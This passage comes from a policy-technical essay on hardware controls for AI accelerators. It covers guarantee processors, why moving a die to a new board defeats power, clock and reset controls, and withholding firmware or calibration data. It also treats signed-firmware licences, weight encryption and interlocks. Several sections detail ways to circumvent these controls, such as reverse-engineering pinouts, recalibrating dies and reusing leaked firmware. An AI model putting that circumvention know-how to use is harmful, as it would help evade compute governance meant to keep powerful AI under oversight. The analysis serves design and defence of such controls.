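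Suppose, as an invented example, that an accelerator performs at most 4 trillion operations per joule and has a licence for 10²² operations. It may then use 2.5 billion joules, enough for about 29 days at 1,000 watts. The OAM standard recommends that power sensors be accurate within 2 per cent, and a 2 per cent error would shift the limit by about 14 hours. The larger uncertainty is *η*, which depends on the software and the number format. If the authorizer sets *η* too low, the owner gets more computation than the licence allows. If the owner's software is inefficient, the energy allowance runs out before the licensed operations are complete.

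Counting clock cycles on the board is cruder. The main OAM reference clock runs at 100 megahertz, and an accelerator normally generates its much faster internal clocks from such a reference. The count therefore measures how long the chip runs but gives little indication of how much work it does. Petrie and Aarne add that an owner could secretly leave a chip idle to save its allowance for later. They suggest requiring usage reports to prevent this. A licence that expires on a fixed date would also prevent it.

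Someone with physical access might tamper with the wires that carry these readings. For meters in general, Petrie suggests comparing several readings and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree. On a board, an enclosure would also have to protect the enable and reset wires, since altering them could bypass the guarantee processor without moving the die.

### Lasers and analog voltages

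A photonic processor also needs light, so a guarantee processor could control the laser. Cutting the laser's current would stop the optical computation even if the electronics stayed on. Dimming the laser should make the results noisier. Where one light source supplies several wavelengths, as in the Heidelberg machine, switching some off should reduce how much work the processor does in parallel. These possibilities are inferences from how photonic hardware works, because the published designs for guarantee processors concentrate on digital accelerators.

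Analog chips need reference voltages, the fixed levels against which their converters measure signals. If a guarantee processor shifts these levels, the chip may still run but will give wrong answers. Chips that keep their weights without power usually need a higher voltage to change a weight than to read it. A guarantee processor that controls only this higher voltage could let an owner run an approved model but not load another one or train on the chip. Some chips may generate the higher voltage on the die, as flash memory commonly does, so the board would have no such supply to cut.

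### The reproducible-inputs argument

All of these controls act on the connections between the board and the die. The reproducible-inputs argument explains why they stop working when someone moves the die, however secure the guarantee processor is. It has three premises:

1. A die's behaviour depends only on its physical inputs and the state it retains.
2. This die holds no secret and no state tied to its board.
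3. The new owner can supply the same inputs.

The die's output depends only on what enters the die and what it retains. Moving the die does not change what it retains in any way that matters (the second premise), and the new board can reproduce everything that enters the die (the third). Therefore, the die will work on the new board as it did on the old one.

The first premise is hard to dispute if "inputs" covers everything physical that reaches the die, including heat and light. Electrical noise makes analog results vary a little, but this happens on any board.

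Whether the second premise is true depends on the product. It is false for some accelerators, but it can be true even of a die that has a root of trust. A die that holds only its maker's public key can reject unsigned firmware, but the key is not secret and is not tied to the board, so genuine firmware will also run on an ungoverned board, as it does on the converted gaming cards. The OAM standard requires secure boot, but that alone would not stop someone from moving a module.

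The third premise is easy to satisfy for power, clocks and reset. The licence check may be cryptographically strong, but it takes place between the authorizer and the guarantee processor. The die receives only voltages, a clock and a reset signal, which are the same with or without a licence, so someone who moves the die does not need to forge one.

The new owner can usually look these inputs up or measure them on a working board:

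| Input | How to learn what the die needs | What can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Datasheet or measurement | Adjustable regulators |
| Clock | Datasheet or measurement | An ordinary oscillator |
| Reset | Datasheet or observation of a normal start | A small controller |
| Laser light | Measurement of wavelength and brightness | The original laser or a matching one |
| Analog voltages | Datasheet or measurement | Precise voltage sources |

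Makers publish much of this information because their customers need it to design boards. AMD's *Kria K24 SOM Data Sheet* (2025) lists the steps for powering on a computing module, and Intel's *Power Sequence* refers designers to a guide for its Agilex 7 programmable chips. The inputs can also vary somewhat. An OAM module, for example, accepts a main supply of 44 to 59.5 volts.

The OAM standard makes reuse even easier. Facebook's *Sharing a common form factor for accelerator modules* describes the standard's aim as letting different accelerators share a common design, and Intel's *Habana Deep Learning Solutions Support OCP OAM Specification* presents it as a way to make hardware from different makers work together. If the guarantee processor is on the baseboard, someone can unplug the module, including its regulators, and put it in a compatible baseboard without soldering. The guarantee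 processor should therefore at least be on the module.

Even there, control over power, clocks and reset ends when someone removes the accelerator's package. Control over lasers and analog voltages also ends then if the new owner can reproduce them. An analog die that still holds its weights may not need the higher programming voltage, because the new owner can run the model already stored in it.

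### Unusual voltages and undocumented start-up

A maker would achieve little by choosing unusual supply voltages to make the third premise false, because an adjustable regulator can produce them and anyone with a working board can measure them. The OAM standard even requires modules to report their own sensor readings, including voltage.

An undocumented start-up sequence is a stronger obstacle, because someone trying to work it out may ruin some expensive dies. For example, in a design guide for its old 855PM chipset, Intel warns that applying one reference voltage in the wrong order can damage diodes inside a companion chip. Once the sequence is known, however, it works for every die of the same design.

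Bitcoin hobbyists have already done this kind of work. The Chinese company Bitmain does not publish documentation for its specialised mining chips. The first prototype of Bitaxe, an open-source mining board, used chips from decommissioned Bitmain machines, according to Solo Satoshi, a vendor of mining hardware. The board's designer had reverse-engineered the chips and published a complete design for others to copy. Later chips had different pin layouts, so each required new work. No BS Bitcoin's *BitAxe Supra* quotes a developer who called one of these adaptations "another huge effort".

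For the next version, the designers used a chip that was not yet sold separately. No BS Bitcoin's *bitaxeGamma* reports that the best source was a finished mining machine, which contains 195 of these chips. Others have since built on the same few chips, and D-Central's *Bitaxe Encyclopedia* lists boards that connect two to eight of them.

Nvidia's secrecy about SXM2, an older connector for data-centre GPUs, was no more effective. The company keeps the pin layout under non-disclosure agreements, but in *Reverse Engineering the Nvidia SXM2 Socket*, bbenchoff (2025) worked it out from an adapter board available in China. *Hacking a Server-Grade NVIDIA GPU Into a Home Desktop* describes a hobbyist who bought a V100 module from a data centre for about $250 and used another company's adapter to run it in a desktop computer.

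Neither example matches the removal of a bare AI die. Mining chips are much simpler than AI accelerators, and an SXM2 module keeps its own regulators when moved. But hobbyists and small suppliers did this work, and a state could spend far more.

The cost of this work is part of *F*, the one-off cost of developing a conversion method, so it adds little to each device in a large operation. If the maker changes its pin layout and start-up sequence with every generation, the new owner has to pay *F* again for each generation, but not for each die. However, voltages that the maker adjusts for each die are a form of calibration data, which someone has to obtain or measure for every die.

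### Scarce lasers

Lasers may be a more lasting obstacle, because the new owner needs a light source for every device, or at least every group that shares one. Huawei's need for high-bandwidth memory shows how a shortage of one part can limit the number of useful accelerators.

But Huawei obtained its dies without memory, whereas someone who takes a photonic die from a governed board usually has the board's laser as well. Unless something ties the laser to that board, they can move both to another board. They then need to design the new optical connection only once, although attaching and aligning fibres may take work for each device. A laser shortage would do more to limit the use of dies diverted before assembly, since those arrive without lasers.

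### Four ways to escape the argument

The first three approaches make a premise false. The fourth doesn't prevent the die from working elsewhere but is meant to limit the consequences.

- **Keep an input secret.** The third premise fails if the die needs something that its new owner can neither measure nor obtain, such as secret firmware or calibration data. One leak may be enough to defeat this if every die of a design uses the same secret.
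- **Make removal destroy the die.** The second premise fails because the die's condition now depends on whether someone has removed it from its board. This also imposes a cost for every die.
- **Put a secret in the die or its package.** The second premise fails here too. The die can use the secret to recognise its own guarantee processor and can demand a fresh response each time, so a recording of old signals is useless. A licence check inside the die can achieve something similar with only a public key, as in Petrie's off-switch design. In that case the third premise fails, because the new owner cannot sign a licence.
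- **Detect the loss.** All three premises remain true, but inspectors learn that a die is missing and can respond. A board that stops requesting licences would be one sign. An owner could keep an empty board requesting them, so the authorizer would also need evidence that the accelerator is still there, such as power readings or a physical inspection.

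## Withholding firmware and calibration data

A digital accelerator usually needs firmware before it can do useful work, and an analog or photonic processor also needs calibration data, the corrections that its maker measures for each die. If a guarantee processor controls this information, a die on another board won't have it. While the information stays secret, it is harder to reproduce than the voltages and clock signals that a die needs, which anyone can look up or measure.

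### Releasing firmware at each start

Firmware usually sits in a flash memory chip on the board, and the accelerator reads it when it starts. A guarantee processor placed between the two could work like this:

1. The maker encrypts the firmware before storing it in the flash chip and puts the key in the guarantee processor's protected memory.
2. When the board starts, the guarantee processor holds the accelerator in reset and looks for a valid licence.
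3. If it finds one, it decrypts the firmware and checks that nobody has altered it.
4. It ends the reset and supplies the plain firmware over the wires that would otherwise lead straight to the flash chip.
5. The accelerator holds the firmware in memory that empties when the power goes off, so the next start requires another release.

Someone who removes the accelerator gets a die without firmware, and the flash chip contains only encrypted data. The third premise of the reproducible-inputs argument, that the new owner can supply the same inputs, is false as long as the firmware stays secret. The scheme does not work if the accelerator keeps a copy of the firmware in its own permanent memory. It also acts only at startup, so an accelerator that is already running when its licence expires will keep running until something stops it. The guarantee processor therefore still has to be able to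 cut the power.

The wiring is the weak point because a die without security circuits can't decrypt anything. The firmware has to cross the board unencrypted at every start, and an owner with an intact board could record it there. Petrie and Aarne describe a similar problem with keys derived from a physical unclonable function (PUF). Even if the hardware hides the key well at rest, the key passes through wires and registers whenever the device uses it, and laboratory probes may be able to read it there. Only an enclosure around the guarantee processor, the accelerator and the wires between them would protect the firmware on a working board.

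### How servers guard components without a root of trust

Much of the hardware for this already exists. Large data-centre operators put small security chips beside components that cannot check their own firmware. In such a pair, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017) calls the device that needs help to update, check or restore its firmware the "symbiont device" and the device that helps it the "host device". The host must itself meet the guidelines for every function it performs for the symbiont. The 2017 document was the draft of Special Publication 800-193 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which announced the final version in *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks* (2018). An accelerator without a root of trust would be the symbiont and the guarantee processor its host.

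Microsoft's version is Cerberus, a microcontroller that, according to Microsoft, intercepts the host computer's access to flash memory and covers add-on devices as well as the motherboard. *Project Cerberus* explains that the chip compares each component's firmware with a list of authorized versions, then sends its measurements to a service that decides whether the server may join Microsoft's cloud.

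Google's Titan chip sits in the same place. McCune and Altherr (2017), in *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement*, report a trial at Google with the boot firmware of Intel-based servers, the firmware of the servers' management controllers, and the firmware of a network card's microcontroller. Titan can also hold a whole board in reset at any time. The paper contrasts this with a security chip mounted to one side, which an attacker can ignore until the system needs a key that the chip holds.

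In the trial, Google had to slow the connection to the flash chip to give Titan time to inspect the data, which made startup longer. A network card has to be ready when the host computer looks for its devices, and Google's card met that deadline with little time to spare. An accelerator on a similar card would face the same deadline, and decryption would add to the delay. Google could avoid some of the wait by checking a new firmware version in the background while the old one was still running, but this required about twice as much flash memory.

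Titan and Cerberus both protect the owner of a server from intruders. A guarantee processor may have to protect firmware from the owner, and this difference shows in several places:

- NIST's draft permits some devices to accept new firmware when a person physically present at the machine approves it, without checking a signature. Regenscheid warns that this leaves them open to rogue administrators and puts physical protection outside the scope of the guidelines.
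- The draft also separates authentic firmware, which really comes from the maker, from an authorized update, which somebody has permission to install. That permission usually comes from the owner. On a governed accelerator, it would have to come from the authorizer.
- OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency*, part of an open specification for platform roots of trust, gives weight to recovery, meaning that a system returns to a known good state after an attack. A guarantee processor may need to leave an accelerator unusable.

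Microsoft counts malicious insiders with access to hardware among the threats that Cerberus addresses. Cerberus's checks would probably catch an insider who rewrites a server's flash memory. But they do not apply to a component that an insider removes and runs elsewhere, and that component does not need to be admitted to Microsoft's cloud.

McCune and Altherr of Google were unsure at first whether the Titan security chip would be fast and reliable enough, so the board designs had to allow for leaving it out or bypassing it. They came to see this option as useful in itself, because buyers of open server designs could then fit their own security module. The components Titan protects can evidently run without it, which is good engineering for a server but is what a board-level guarantee processor has to prevent.

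The Open Compute Project's *OCP Security Announces Version 1.0 Specs for Root of Trust* goes further than the symbiont model and calls for every peripheral to have its own root of trust in addition to the server's main one. A peripheral here means an extension card, so a maker could meet the requirement with a separate chip on the card. That chip would stay behind if someone desoldered the accelerator.

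### One leak serves every die

Even a perfect enclosure cannot protect copies of the firmware stored elsewhere. Petrie and Aarne consider a design in which opening the enclosure destroys the key to data the accelerator needs, such as its firmware. They doubt that this would stop a sophisticated adversary, who would need to obtain the firmware only once to unlock every device, and they point out that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Giving each board a different encryption key does not help, because all the keys unlock the same firmware.

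A leak of the firmware and calibration data is therefore part of *F*, the one-off cost. If the leak cost $5 million, a figure made up for illustration, it would add $50 per die across 100,000 dies. Withholding the data is least effective against a state that wants to convert a whole stock of accelerators, which is the case a licensing rule most needs to cover, and most effective against someone with a handful of stolen ones.

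Releasing new firmware often would do little to limit the damage from a leak, because a die that keeps no record of firmware versions will run the leaked version indefinitely. Only a hardware change would make the leaked firmware useless, and only on the new hardware.

A die that doesn't check signatures will also run firmware written from scratch. Writing it could take considerable effort, since the firmware of a large accelerator may have to start the memory interfaces, manage power and distribute work among many processing blocks. Without documentation, the writer would have to find out how each of these functions works. The mining hobbyists managed this for a much simpler chip, and a state could hire people who had worked on the original firmware. The new owner can also leave out any function that their software doesn't use. Like leaked firmware, the finished version would run on every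 die of that design.

For some photonic dies, there is nothing to withhold. The Heidelberg die, for example, runs no code. Anyone who moved it would have to build or take the surrounding electronics anyway, and could write new programs for them.

### Licensing firmware on a die that checks signatures

The firmware no longer has to be secret if the die checks its signature and every version the die will accept requires a licence.

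In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) uses signed firmware to enforce the licence files described earlier. The chip runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and that firmware will not compute without an unused licence. The firmware also contains the regulator's public key, so the signature requirement prevents an owner from substituting another key and issuing their own licences. The design needs no guarantee processor. If all the checks are on the die, moving it to a new board achieves nothing, because the same firmware will require a licence there.

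Firmware-based licensing needs three things from the chip: a signature check, protection against old firmware, and permanent memory that an attacker cannot easily change. Firmware that the manufacturer signed before the licensing rule existed would pass the signature check and run without a licence. To block it, a chip with rollback protection stores the lowest version number it will accept, and that number can only rise. Petrie notes that even one faulty release would let owners exploit the fault indefinitely by not installing later updates. He therefore wants chips to prove by attestation that their stored number has risen.

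The permanent memory records which licences the chip has used. If that record is in an ordinary flash chip on the board, an owner could save a copy, use a licence, restore the copy and use the licence again. Someone who moves the die to a new board would also supply the flash chip. Petrie suggests using the chip's eFuses, links that a circuit can alter only once, but estimates that only tens or hundreds of bits may be free. If 100 bits were free and each licence used one, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover a five-year life. The alternative is to request a new licence at every start.

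This approach can still fail for every die at once if somebody steals the manufacturer's signing key or persuades an employee to sign altered firmware. However, a signing key is easier to protect than secret firmware, because the key can stay in one guarded place while the firmware has to reach every board. An attacker can also physically attack the signature check, but has to repeat the attack on each chip. Petrie expects such attacks to need costly equipment and to be hard to perform reliably on thousands of chips. Petrie and Aarne mention the common defence of repeating important steps and looking for inconsistencies.

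The main attraction of this approach is that it could be deployed quickly. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, and that deployment, including on chips already sold, would be possible within a year. In comparison, Petrie and Aarne estimated that accelerators with integrated guarantee hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. To encourage owners of existing chips to install the update, Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases.

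Nvidia's chips are the usual example of hardware that could support such licences, but the public evidence does not establish whether the GPU checks its own firmware. According to the product brief for a version of the H100, as quoted by Petrie, a "CEC device" checks the contents of the GPU's firmware memory before the GPU may start from it. The wording suggests a controller separate from the GPU, in the same position as Titan. If only that controller checked the firmware, somebody could remove the GPU from the board and load modified firmware on it. The H100 also has a hardware root of trust, so the GPU may well make its own check. The converted gaming cards do not show whether it does, because the workshops that make them have no reason to load anything except genuine firmware. An authorizer who wanted to rely on firmware licences should have this tested with the GPU package alone.

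A young company cannot add a signature check to a finished die with a firmware update. For such a die, the remaining way to keep one set of leaked data from working on every unit is to withhold data that differs from die to die.

### What photonic calibration corrects

Calibration data is the obvious candidate for withholding. Photonic dies need calibration because manufacturing makes each one slightly different, and those differences could also identify a die.

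Many photonic processors compute in a mesh of interferometers. An interferometer takes in two beams of light, mixes them, delays one slightly and mixes them again. The delay is a phase, an angle usually written *θ*. In an ideal interferometer, a share cos²(*θ*/2) of the light from one input crosses to the opposite output. A second phase setting shifts the phase of one beam relative to the other without changing how the light divides. Together, the two settings let the interferometer perform any lossless operation on a pair of beams, apart from phases that later parts of the mesh can supply.

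A mesh with *N* inputs needs one interferometer for each pair of inputs, or *N*(*N* − 1)/2 in total. Each interferometer has two phase settings, and each of the *N* outputs needs one more, so the mesh has *N*² settings. For *N* = 64, that means 2,016 interferometers and 4,096 settings. A single mesh can only redistribute light, so to multiply by an arbitrary table of weights, designers can use two meshes with a row of dimmers between them, which roughly doubles both numbers.

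The electronics commonly set each phase with a small heater. To a first approximation,

*θ* = *θ*₀ + *κP*,

where *P* is the heater's power, *κ* is its effect per watt and *θ*₀ is the phase with the heater off. Tiny differences in the width of the light paths make *θ*₀ vary from one interferometer to the next, and *κ* varies as well. Calibration finds both numbers, so that the electronics can apply the power (*θ* − *θ*₀)/*κ* for any phase they need. Without them, the errors can be large. If an interferometer should send half of its light across and *θ*₀ is wrong by 0.5 radians, it may send only 26 per cent.

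Small errors also accumulate. In a common layout, light crosses up to *N* columns of interferometers, and independent errors grow roughly with the square root of the number crossed. An error of 1 per cent in each of 64 columns would become about 8 per cent at the output.

Some errors are harder to remove. The parts that mix the beams rarely divide the light exactly equally, as they should, and the phase settings can only partly correct for this. Each heater also warms its neighbours, so the right power for one interferometer depends on the settings around it. Even the Heidelberg processor, with only 27 weights, kept a sizeable error after calibration.

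### Offsets, gains and drift in analog memory

Analog in-memory chips need corrections of the same general kind. If *x*ᵢ is the input on row *i* and *G*ᵢⱼ is the conductance that represents a cell's weight, column *j* of a real crossbar gives approximately

*y*ⱼ = *g*ⱼ Σᵢ *G*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ + *o*ⱼ,

where *o*ⱼ is an offset, a reading that appears even when every input is zero, and *g*ⱼ is a gain, which stretches or shrinks the result. Both come largely from the amplifiers and converters at the end of the column.

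The offset and gain corrections are easy to measure. The output at zero input gives the offset, and the outputs for known inputs to cells holding a known pattern give the gain. A hypothetical chip with 64 crossbars of 256 columns each would need 32,768 corrections, two per column. Each crossbar can read many columns at once, so the measurement could take seconds, even with many repetitions to average out noise.

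Drift is more troublesome. Phase-change memory stores a weight in the structure of a small piece of material, and its conductance falls with time, approximately as

*G*(*t*) = *G*(*t*₀) (*t*/*t*₀)^(−*ν*).

Suppose a typical cell has *ν* = 0.05. A day after a first reading at one second, its conductance has fallen to about 57 per cent of that reading. A single scale factor for the whole array corrects the average but leaves a cell with *ν* = 0.04 about 12 per cent too high and one with *ν* = 0.06 about 11 per cent too low. Correcting these errors requires repeatedly rewriting the weights or measuring the array again during the chip's normal life.

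### Measuring a die again

Someone who has taken the die may be able to recreate its calibration file by measuring the die, without stealing the file. For a mesh of interferometers, the usual approach is to send light into a known input and vary one setting until a detector's reading reaches a maximum or minimum. This reveals one offset, and the process is repeated for the next interferometer. In some layouts, a mesh can configure itself for a desired calculation in much the same way, adjusting each interferometer in turn until the light goes where it should, which makes the file unnecessary.

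The work this takes depends on the product. As an invented starting point, suppose a test bench needs 0.1 seconds for each setting of a mesh with 64 inputs. It would finish the 4,096 settings in 410 seconds, or about seven minutes. The table shows the time under other invented assumptions, the number of benches needed to process 100,000 dies in a year of nonstop operation, and the cost per die if each bench costs $200,000 and lasts only that year.

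| Assumption | Time per die | Benches | Bench cost per die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds per setting | 7 minutes | 2 | $4 |
| Two meshes instead of one | 14 minutes | 3 | $6 |
| 50 readings for each setting | 5.7 hours | 65 | $130 |
| 10 seconds for each setting, to let the temperature settle | 11.4 hours | 130 | $260 |
| 0.1 seconds for every pair of settings | 9.7 days | 2,660 | $5,320 |

Calibration would be a burden for someone converting accelerators worth $10,000 only under the last assumption, that every heater affects every other and the bench has to measure all 8.4 million combinations. Heat mostly affects close neighbours, so a sensible procedure would skip nearly all the combinations. Other factors could slow the work. If the mesh has detectors only at its outputs, the operator must infer how the interferometers in the middle behave from light that has also passed through many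 others. A processor that uses several wavelengths may need separate corrections for each. Aligning the fibres may take longer than the measurements.

The maker also has to calibrate every die. If calibration took ten days per die, the maker would need thousands of test benches to ship 100,000 dies a year, and the product would hardly be viable. The maker therefore has good reason to speed up calibration, and whatever speeds it up in the factory tends to speed it up for a new owner too.

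The maker could keep an advantage in calibration by measuring dies through extra test connections and disabling those connections before shipping. It also knows the design, which gives it good first guesses, and it can spread the cost of developing the procedure over everything it sells. The new owner, however, can accept lower accuracy than a commercial customer would, or train a neural network on the miscalibrated hardware so that the weights absorb some of the errors.

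Calibration drift also helps the new owner, because if a processor needs recalibrating in the field, the maker has to supply a procedure, and the working board has to contain any light sources and detectors the procedure uses. The guarantee processor could keep the procedure secret and run it only under licence. But the procedure is the same for every die of that design, so a leaked copy would work on all of them, as leaked firmware would.

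### Keeping the file from the owner

Calibration data can bind a die to the guarantee processor only if it is not stored with the die. A maker may well store it in a small memory chip in the package or on the module for convenience. The NIST draft discusses a close parallel, the list of bad sectors on a hard drive. It classes this list as critical data, meaning settings that must be valid for a device to work properly. The guidelines protect such data from corruption and provide for its recovery. A maker who followed them would keep an intact copy nearby and might never consider whether somebody could read it.

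A governed design would encrypt each die's calibration file and leave the key with the guarantee processor or the authorizer. A leak from one board would then unlock only one die, which is the main advantage over withholding firmware. But the maker probably keeps every file for repairs and warranty claims. At two bytes per setting, the file for a 64-input mesh takes up about 8 kilobytes, so the files for 100,000 dies would fit on a memory stick. To preserve the advantage, the maker would have to delete its copies or encrypt them with keys that no single employee could use.

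An owner could also learn the corrections before removing the die. In a machine like Heidelberg's, the converters are outside the photonic die and their voltages pass along accessible wires. Even if the guarantee processor kept the file secret and sent out only the finished voltages, anyone who can choose the weights and measure the voltages could work out the corrections by comparing the two. At the Heidelberg machine's speed, trying a hundred sets of weights would take about six seconds. Here too, an enclosure would have to protect the wires.

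Even the original calibration file might not be enough on a new board. Calibration usually covers the whole signal path, including the amplifiers, the converters, the laser and the cooling. All of these change when the die moves, so the new owner would probably have to recalibrate anyway. Withholding the file would then deprive them of little more than a good starting point.

Lost calibration is therefore an obstacle, but it binds the die only weakly. Unlike withholding firmware, it forces the new owner to repeat work for each die, and that work is the cost *K* in the earlier model. For a mesh that can be measured on a bench in minutes or hours, *K* is likely to be small compared with the price of a valuable accelerator. It matters more for a cheap die, or for a design with few detectors and strong interference between its parts. The largest expense may be working out the calibration procedure,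 which is part of *F*.

Withholding calibration data may add no protection when dies are diverted before assembly. If the maker calibrates each processor only after packaging, there is no data to withhold yet, and whoever receives the dies has to calibrate them anyway.

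## Encrypting weights and controlling the data path

A developer can also encrypt a model's weights, which are often the most valuable data an accelerator handles, so that only chosen guarantee processors can unlock them. Someone who takes the accelerator off its board then loses access to that model. The accelerator can still run any other model, so encryption protects a developer's property much better than it enforces a rule about computing power.

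### From storage to the die

Loading a protected model onto a governed board could take five steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a random key and puts the encrypted file on ordinary disks.
2. The guarantee processor proves its identity by attestation. The developer's server checks the proof and sends back the model key, encrypted with the guarantee processor's public key.
3. The guarantee processor recovers the model key with its private key, decrypts the file piece by piece and checks that nobody has altered it.
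4. It passes the plain weights to the accelerator, which stores them in its memory and starts work.
5. It encrypts the results before they leave the enclosure.

The fourth step is the weak one because the weights, like the firmware, have to cross the board unencrypted. *Enabling Low-Cost Secure Computing on Untrusted In-Memory Architectures* (2025) describes one solution, which is to extend the trusted part of the system to the accelerator. This requires a root of trust in the accelerator, which most existing accelerators lack.

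A die with general-purpose cores could run a decryption program, but the key would have to reach it over the same wires as the weights. The two chips could instead agree on a fresh key by exchanging public messages, which would protect the key from someone who only listens to the wires. But without a secret in the die, the guarantee processor could not distinguish the die from an impostor wired in its place.

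The accelerator's memory is exposed too. *YAVIN* (2026), a design for secure processing in memory, lists the physical attacks on ordinary memory chips as probing the wires, tampering with the data and "cold-boot extraction", which recovers data from the chips shortly after the power goes off. Intel and AMD processors encrypt everything they send to memory to counter these attacks. An accelerator without an encryption engine has to store the weights there unencrypted. High-bandwidth memory inside the package is harder to reach than separate chips on the board, but both then rely on physical protection, so the enclosure has to cover the memory as well.

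Nvidia's H100 avoids the exposed stretch on the board because its encryption engine is in the GPU. But *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that this protection also needs a matching feature in the server's CPU that isolates the customer's software from the machine's operator.

### The interlock

A guarantee processor that decrypts the weights has to sit on the accelerator's data path. It is called an interlock if all data and instructions pass through it. Petrie and Aarne favour this position for strong guarantees because an attacker would find it harder to feed false readings to a device on the main path than to one monitoring from the side. An interlock can also work without depending on the accelerator's internal design. That suits a young company's chip, and the company has to reveal less about the design.

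On an intact board, an interlock could admit only weights that an authorizer has signed, or stop a job that breaks a rule. It also gives a view of work spread over many devices. In a large training run, the traffic between accelerators shows what they are computing together, even if each one seems to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication.

Petrie and Aarne list four places for an interlock: a block on the accelerator die, a small chip beside it, the high-bandwidth memory, or a separate network relay or switch. For a finished die, the separate relay is the easiest to add, but unlike the other three, it stays behind when someone removes the package.

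Their preferred retrofit is to adapt or replace the network interface controller. Current controllers already handle up to 100 gigabytes a second and often include encryption hardware, and Amazon's Nitro system uses a network card as a security boundary between customers. But large cloud companies have their own network protocols and equipment, which would be expensive to adapt. Data that reaches the accelerator from a local disk or a neighbouring GPU also bypasses the network controller, so the guarantee processor would have to cover those paths too to be a complete interlock.

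Interlocks on different boards need keys to exchange data. In Petrie and Aarne's proposed protocol, the operator first declares which devices may send data to which. Each guarantee processor gets the public keys of its permitted recipients, either from a local table or from an outside service that must approve the connection. The processor then generates a random session key for its outgoing data and sends the encrypted key to each recipient.

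Using one key per sender is efficient because AI workloads often send the same data to many devices. But a single compromised recipient could read or forge that sender's traffic. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a digest of what they have sent, which would make forgery easier to detect. Network switches that add up data as it passes through would need their own guarantee processors.

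### What encrypting the traffic costs

Only data that crosses the enclosure's boundary is exposed and needs encryption. With an enclosure around a single package, that includes traffic on the links to other GPUs, but enclosing a whole rack leaves only the rack's external connections to encrypt.

Petrie and Aarne estimate the load for an H100 with AES-GCM, a standard method that both hides data and reveals tampering. The AES part mixes the data in 14 rounds of roughly four operations each, or about 50 operations per byte. Checking for tampering adds about half as much again, which makes 75. If traffic flows at *B* bytes a second and the accelerator can perform *C* operations a second, encryption needs a share of its capacity equal to

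75 *B* / *C*.

For the H100, *C* is 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations on 8-bit integers. The memory, the NVLink connections between GPUs, and PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection to the rest of the server, carry very different amounts of data:

| Traffic | Bytes per second | Operations for encryption | Share of the H100's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 3,000 billion | 225 trillion a second | 11% |
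| NVLink | 900 billion | 67.5 trillion a second | 3% |
| PCIe | 128 billion | 9.6 trillion a second | 0.5% |

The printed calculation for PCIe repeats the memory figure of 3,000 billion bytes, which would give 11 per cent. The stated result of 0.5 per cent matches 128 billion bytes, the PCIe speed that Petrie and Aarne give elsewhere.

These are rough estimates, and a small percentage of an H100's capacity is still a lot of work for a small chip. Encrypting all NVLink traffic would take slightly more operations per second than Lightmatter's photonic processor can perform. A guarantee processor would need dedicated circuits, which encrypt far more efficiently than general-purpose ones. Encryption also takes the equivalent of a larger share of an accelerator's capacity if the accelerator is slow compared with its connections. For one as fast as Lightmatter's, encrypting 128 billion bytes a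 second would take the equivalent of 15 per cent.

Encryption need not cause serious delay. AES-GCM generates a stream of random-looking bits and combines it with the data in one simple step, so hardware can prepare the stream before the data arrives. Each message needs a new nonce, because repeating one could expose secret key material. For an interlock that cannot keep up with all the traffic, Petrie and Aarne suggest checking only a random sample for authenticity, which takes a small fraction of the processing. Sampling can detect forged data but does not keep the weights secret.

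### HETEE, a controller for unmodified accelerators

Researchers have already built part of such a system for another purpose. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou et al., 2019) describes HETEE, which protects customers' data on accelerators that have no security of their own and requires no changes to the accelerators or the server's processor. The paper treats the data centre's administrators as possible attackers, so its problem is close to that of a guarantee processor, which may have to resist the data centre's owner.

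HETEE puts a security controller, PCIe switches and several accelerators in a tamper-resistant box attached to an ordinary server. The controller is a complete small computer and the only part of the system that the customer has to trust. The customer verifies it by attestation and agrees on a key with it, then sends encrypted code and data through the untrusted server. The controller decrypts them, runs the accelerator's driver and software, sends the accelerator unencrypted data and encrypts the result.

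The switches determine which accelerators the server can access. When no customer needs protection, the controller can hand an accelerator over to the server for ordinary work, but it must first clear any leftover data or code. On an Nvidia Titan X, a software reset took about one second, but Zhu and colleagues could not determine everything it cleared. Cutting the power cleared everything but took minutes. A guarantee processor could use the same switching hardware, but it could not release accelerators in this way, because a governed accelerator must have no ungoverned mode.

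The prototype had four Nvidia Tesla M40 GPUs and a programmable chip as the controller. Zhu and colleagues found no GPU driver for the controller's small Arm processor, so the controller decrypted the data and sent it back to the untrusted server, which ran the GPUs. They also used a simpler PCIe bridge instead of the planned switch. These shortcuts are acceptable in a speed test, and the extra copying probably made the prototype slower than a finished system. But the tests did not show that HETEE keeps data secret, and Zhu and colleagues assumed a tamper-resistant box without testing one.

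Across six image-recognition networks on one GPU, HETEE reduced throughput by an average of 12.34 per cent when running trained models and 9.87 per cent during training. The time to process a single request rose by 121.4 per cent. Results varied with the workload. In batches of 16 images, the 8-layer AlexNet ran at 60 per cent of its unprotected speed and the 50-layer ResNet-50 at 99 per cent. Short jobs also gained little from extra GPUs. GoogLeNet ran slower on four protected GPUs than on one unprotected GPU, whereas the unprotected server ran it 1.61 times as fast with four GPUs as with one.

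Zhu and colleagues put the cost of the controller, circuit boards and switches for eight GPUs at $2,779, about 4 per cent of the price of eight V100s, which they price at $8,699 each. This is within the 5 per cent that Petrie and Aarne guess would be tolerable under regulation, but the listed parts do not include a tamper-resistant enclosure.

### Newer external controllers

Later designs have less performance overhead. *Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale* (Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller that sits between a data centre's protected machines and its unprotected accelerators. Unlike HETEE's controller, it is not involved when two protected machines communicate. The average overhead was 1.5 to 5 per cent on AI, database and storage workloads. The circuit takes up 0.46 square millimetres on an older 28-nanometre process, less than a thousandth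 of the area of the largest accelerator dies, so an interlock's logic can be small enough to audit.

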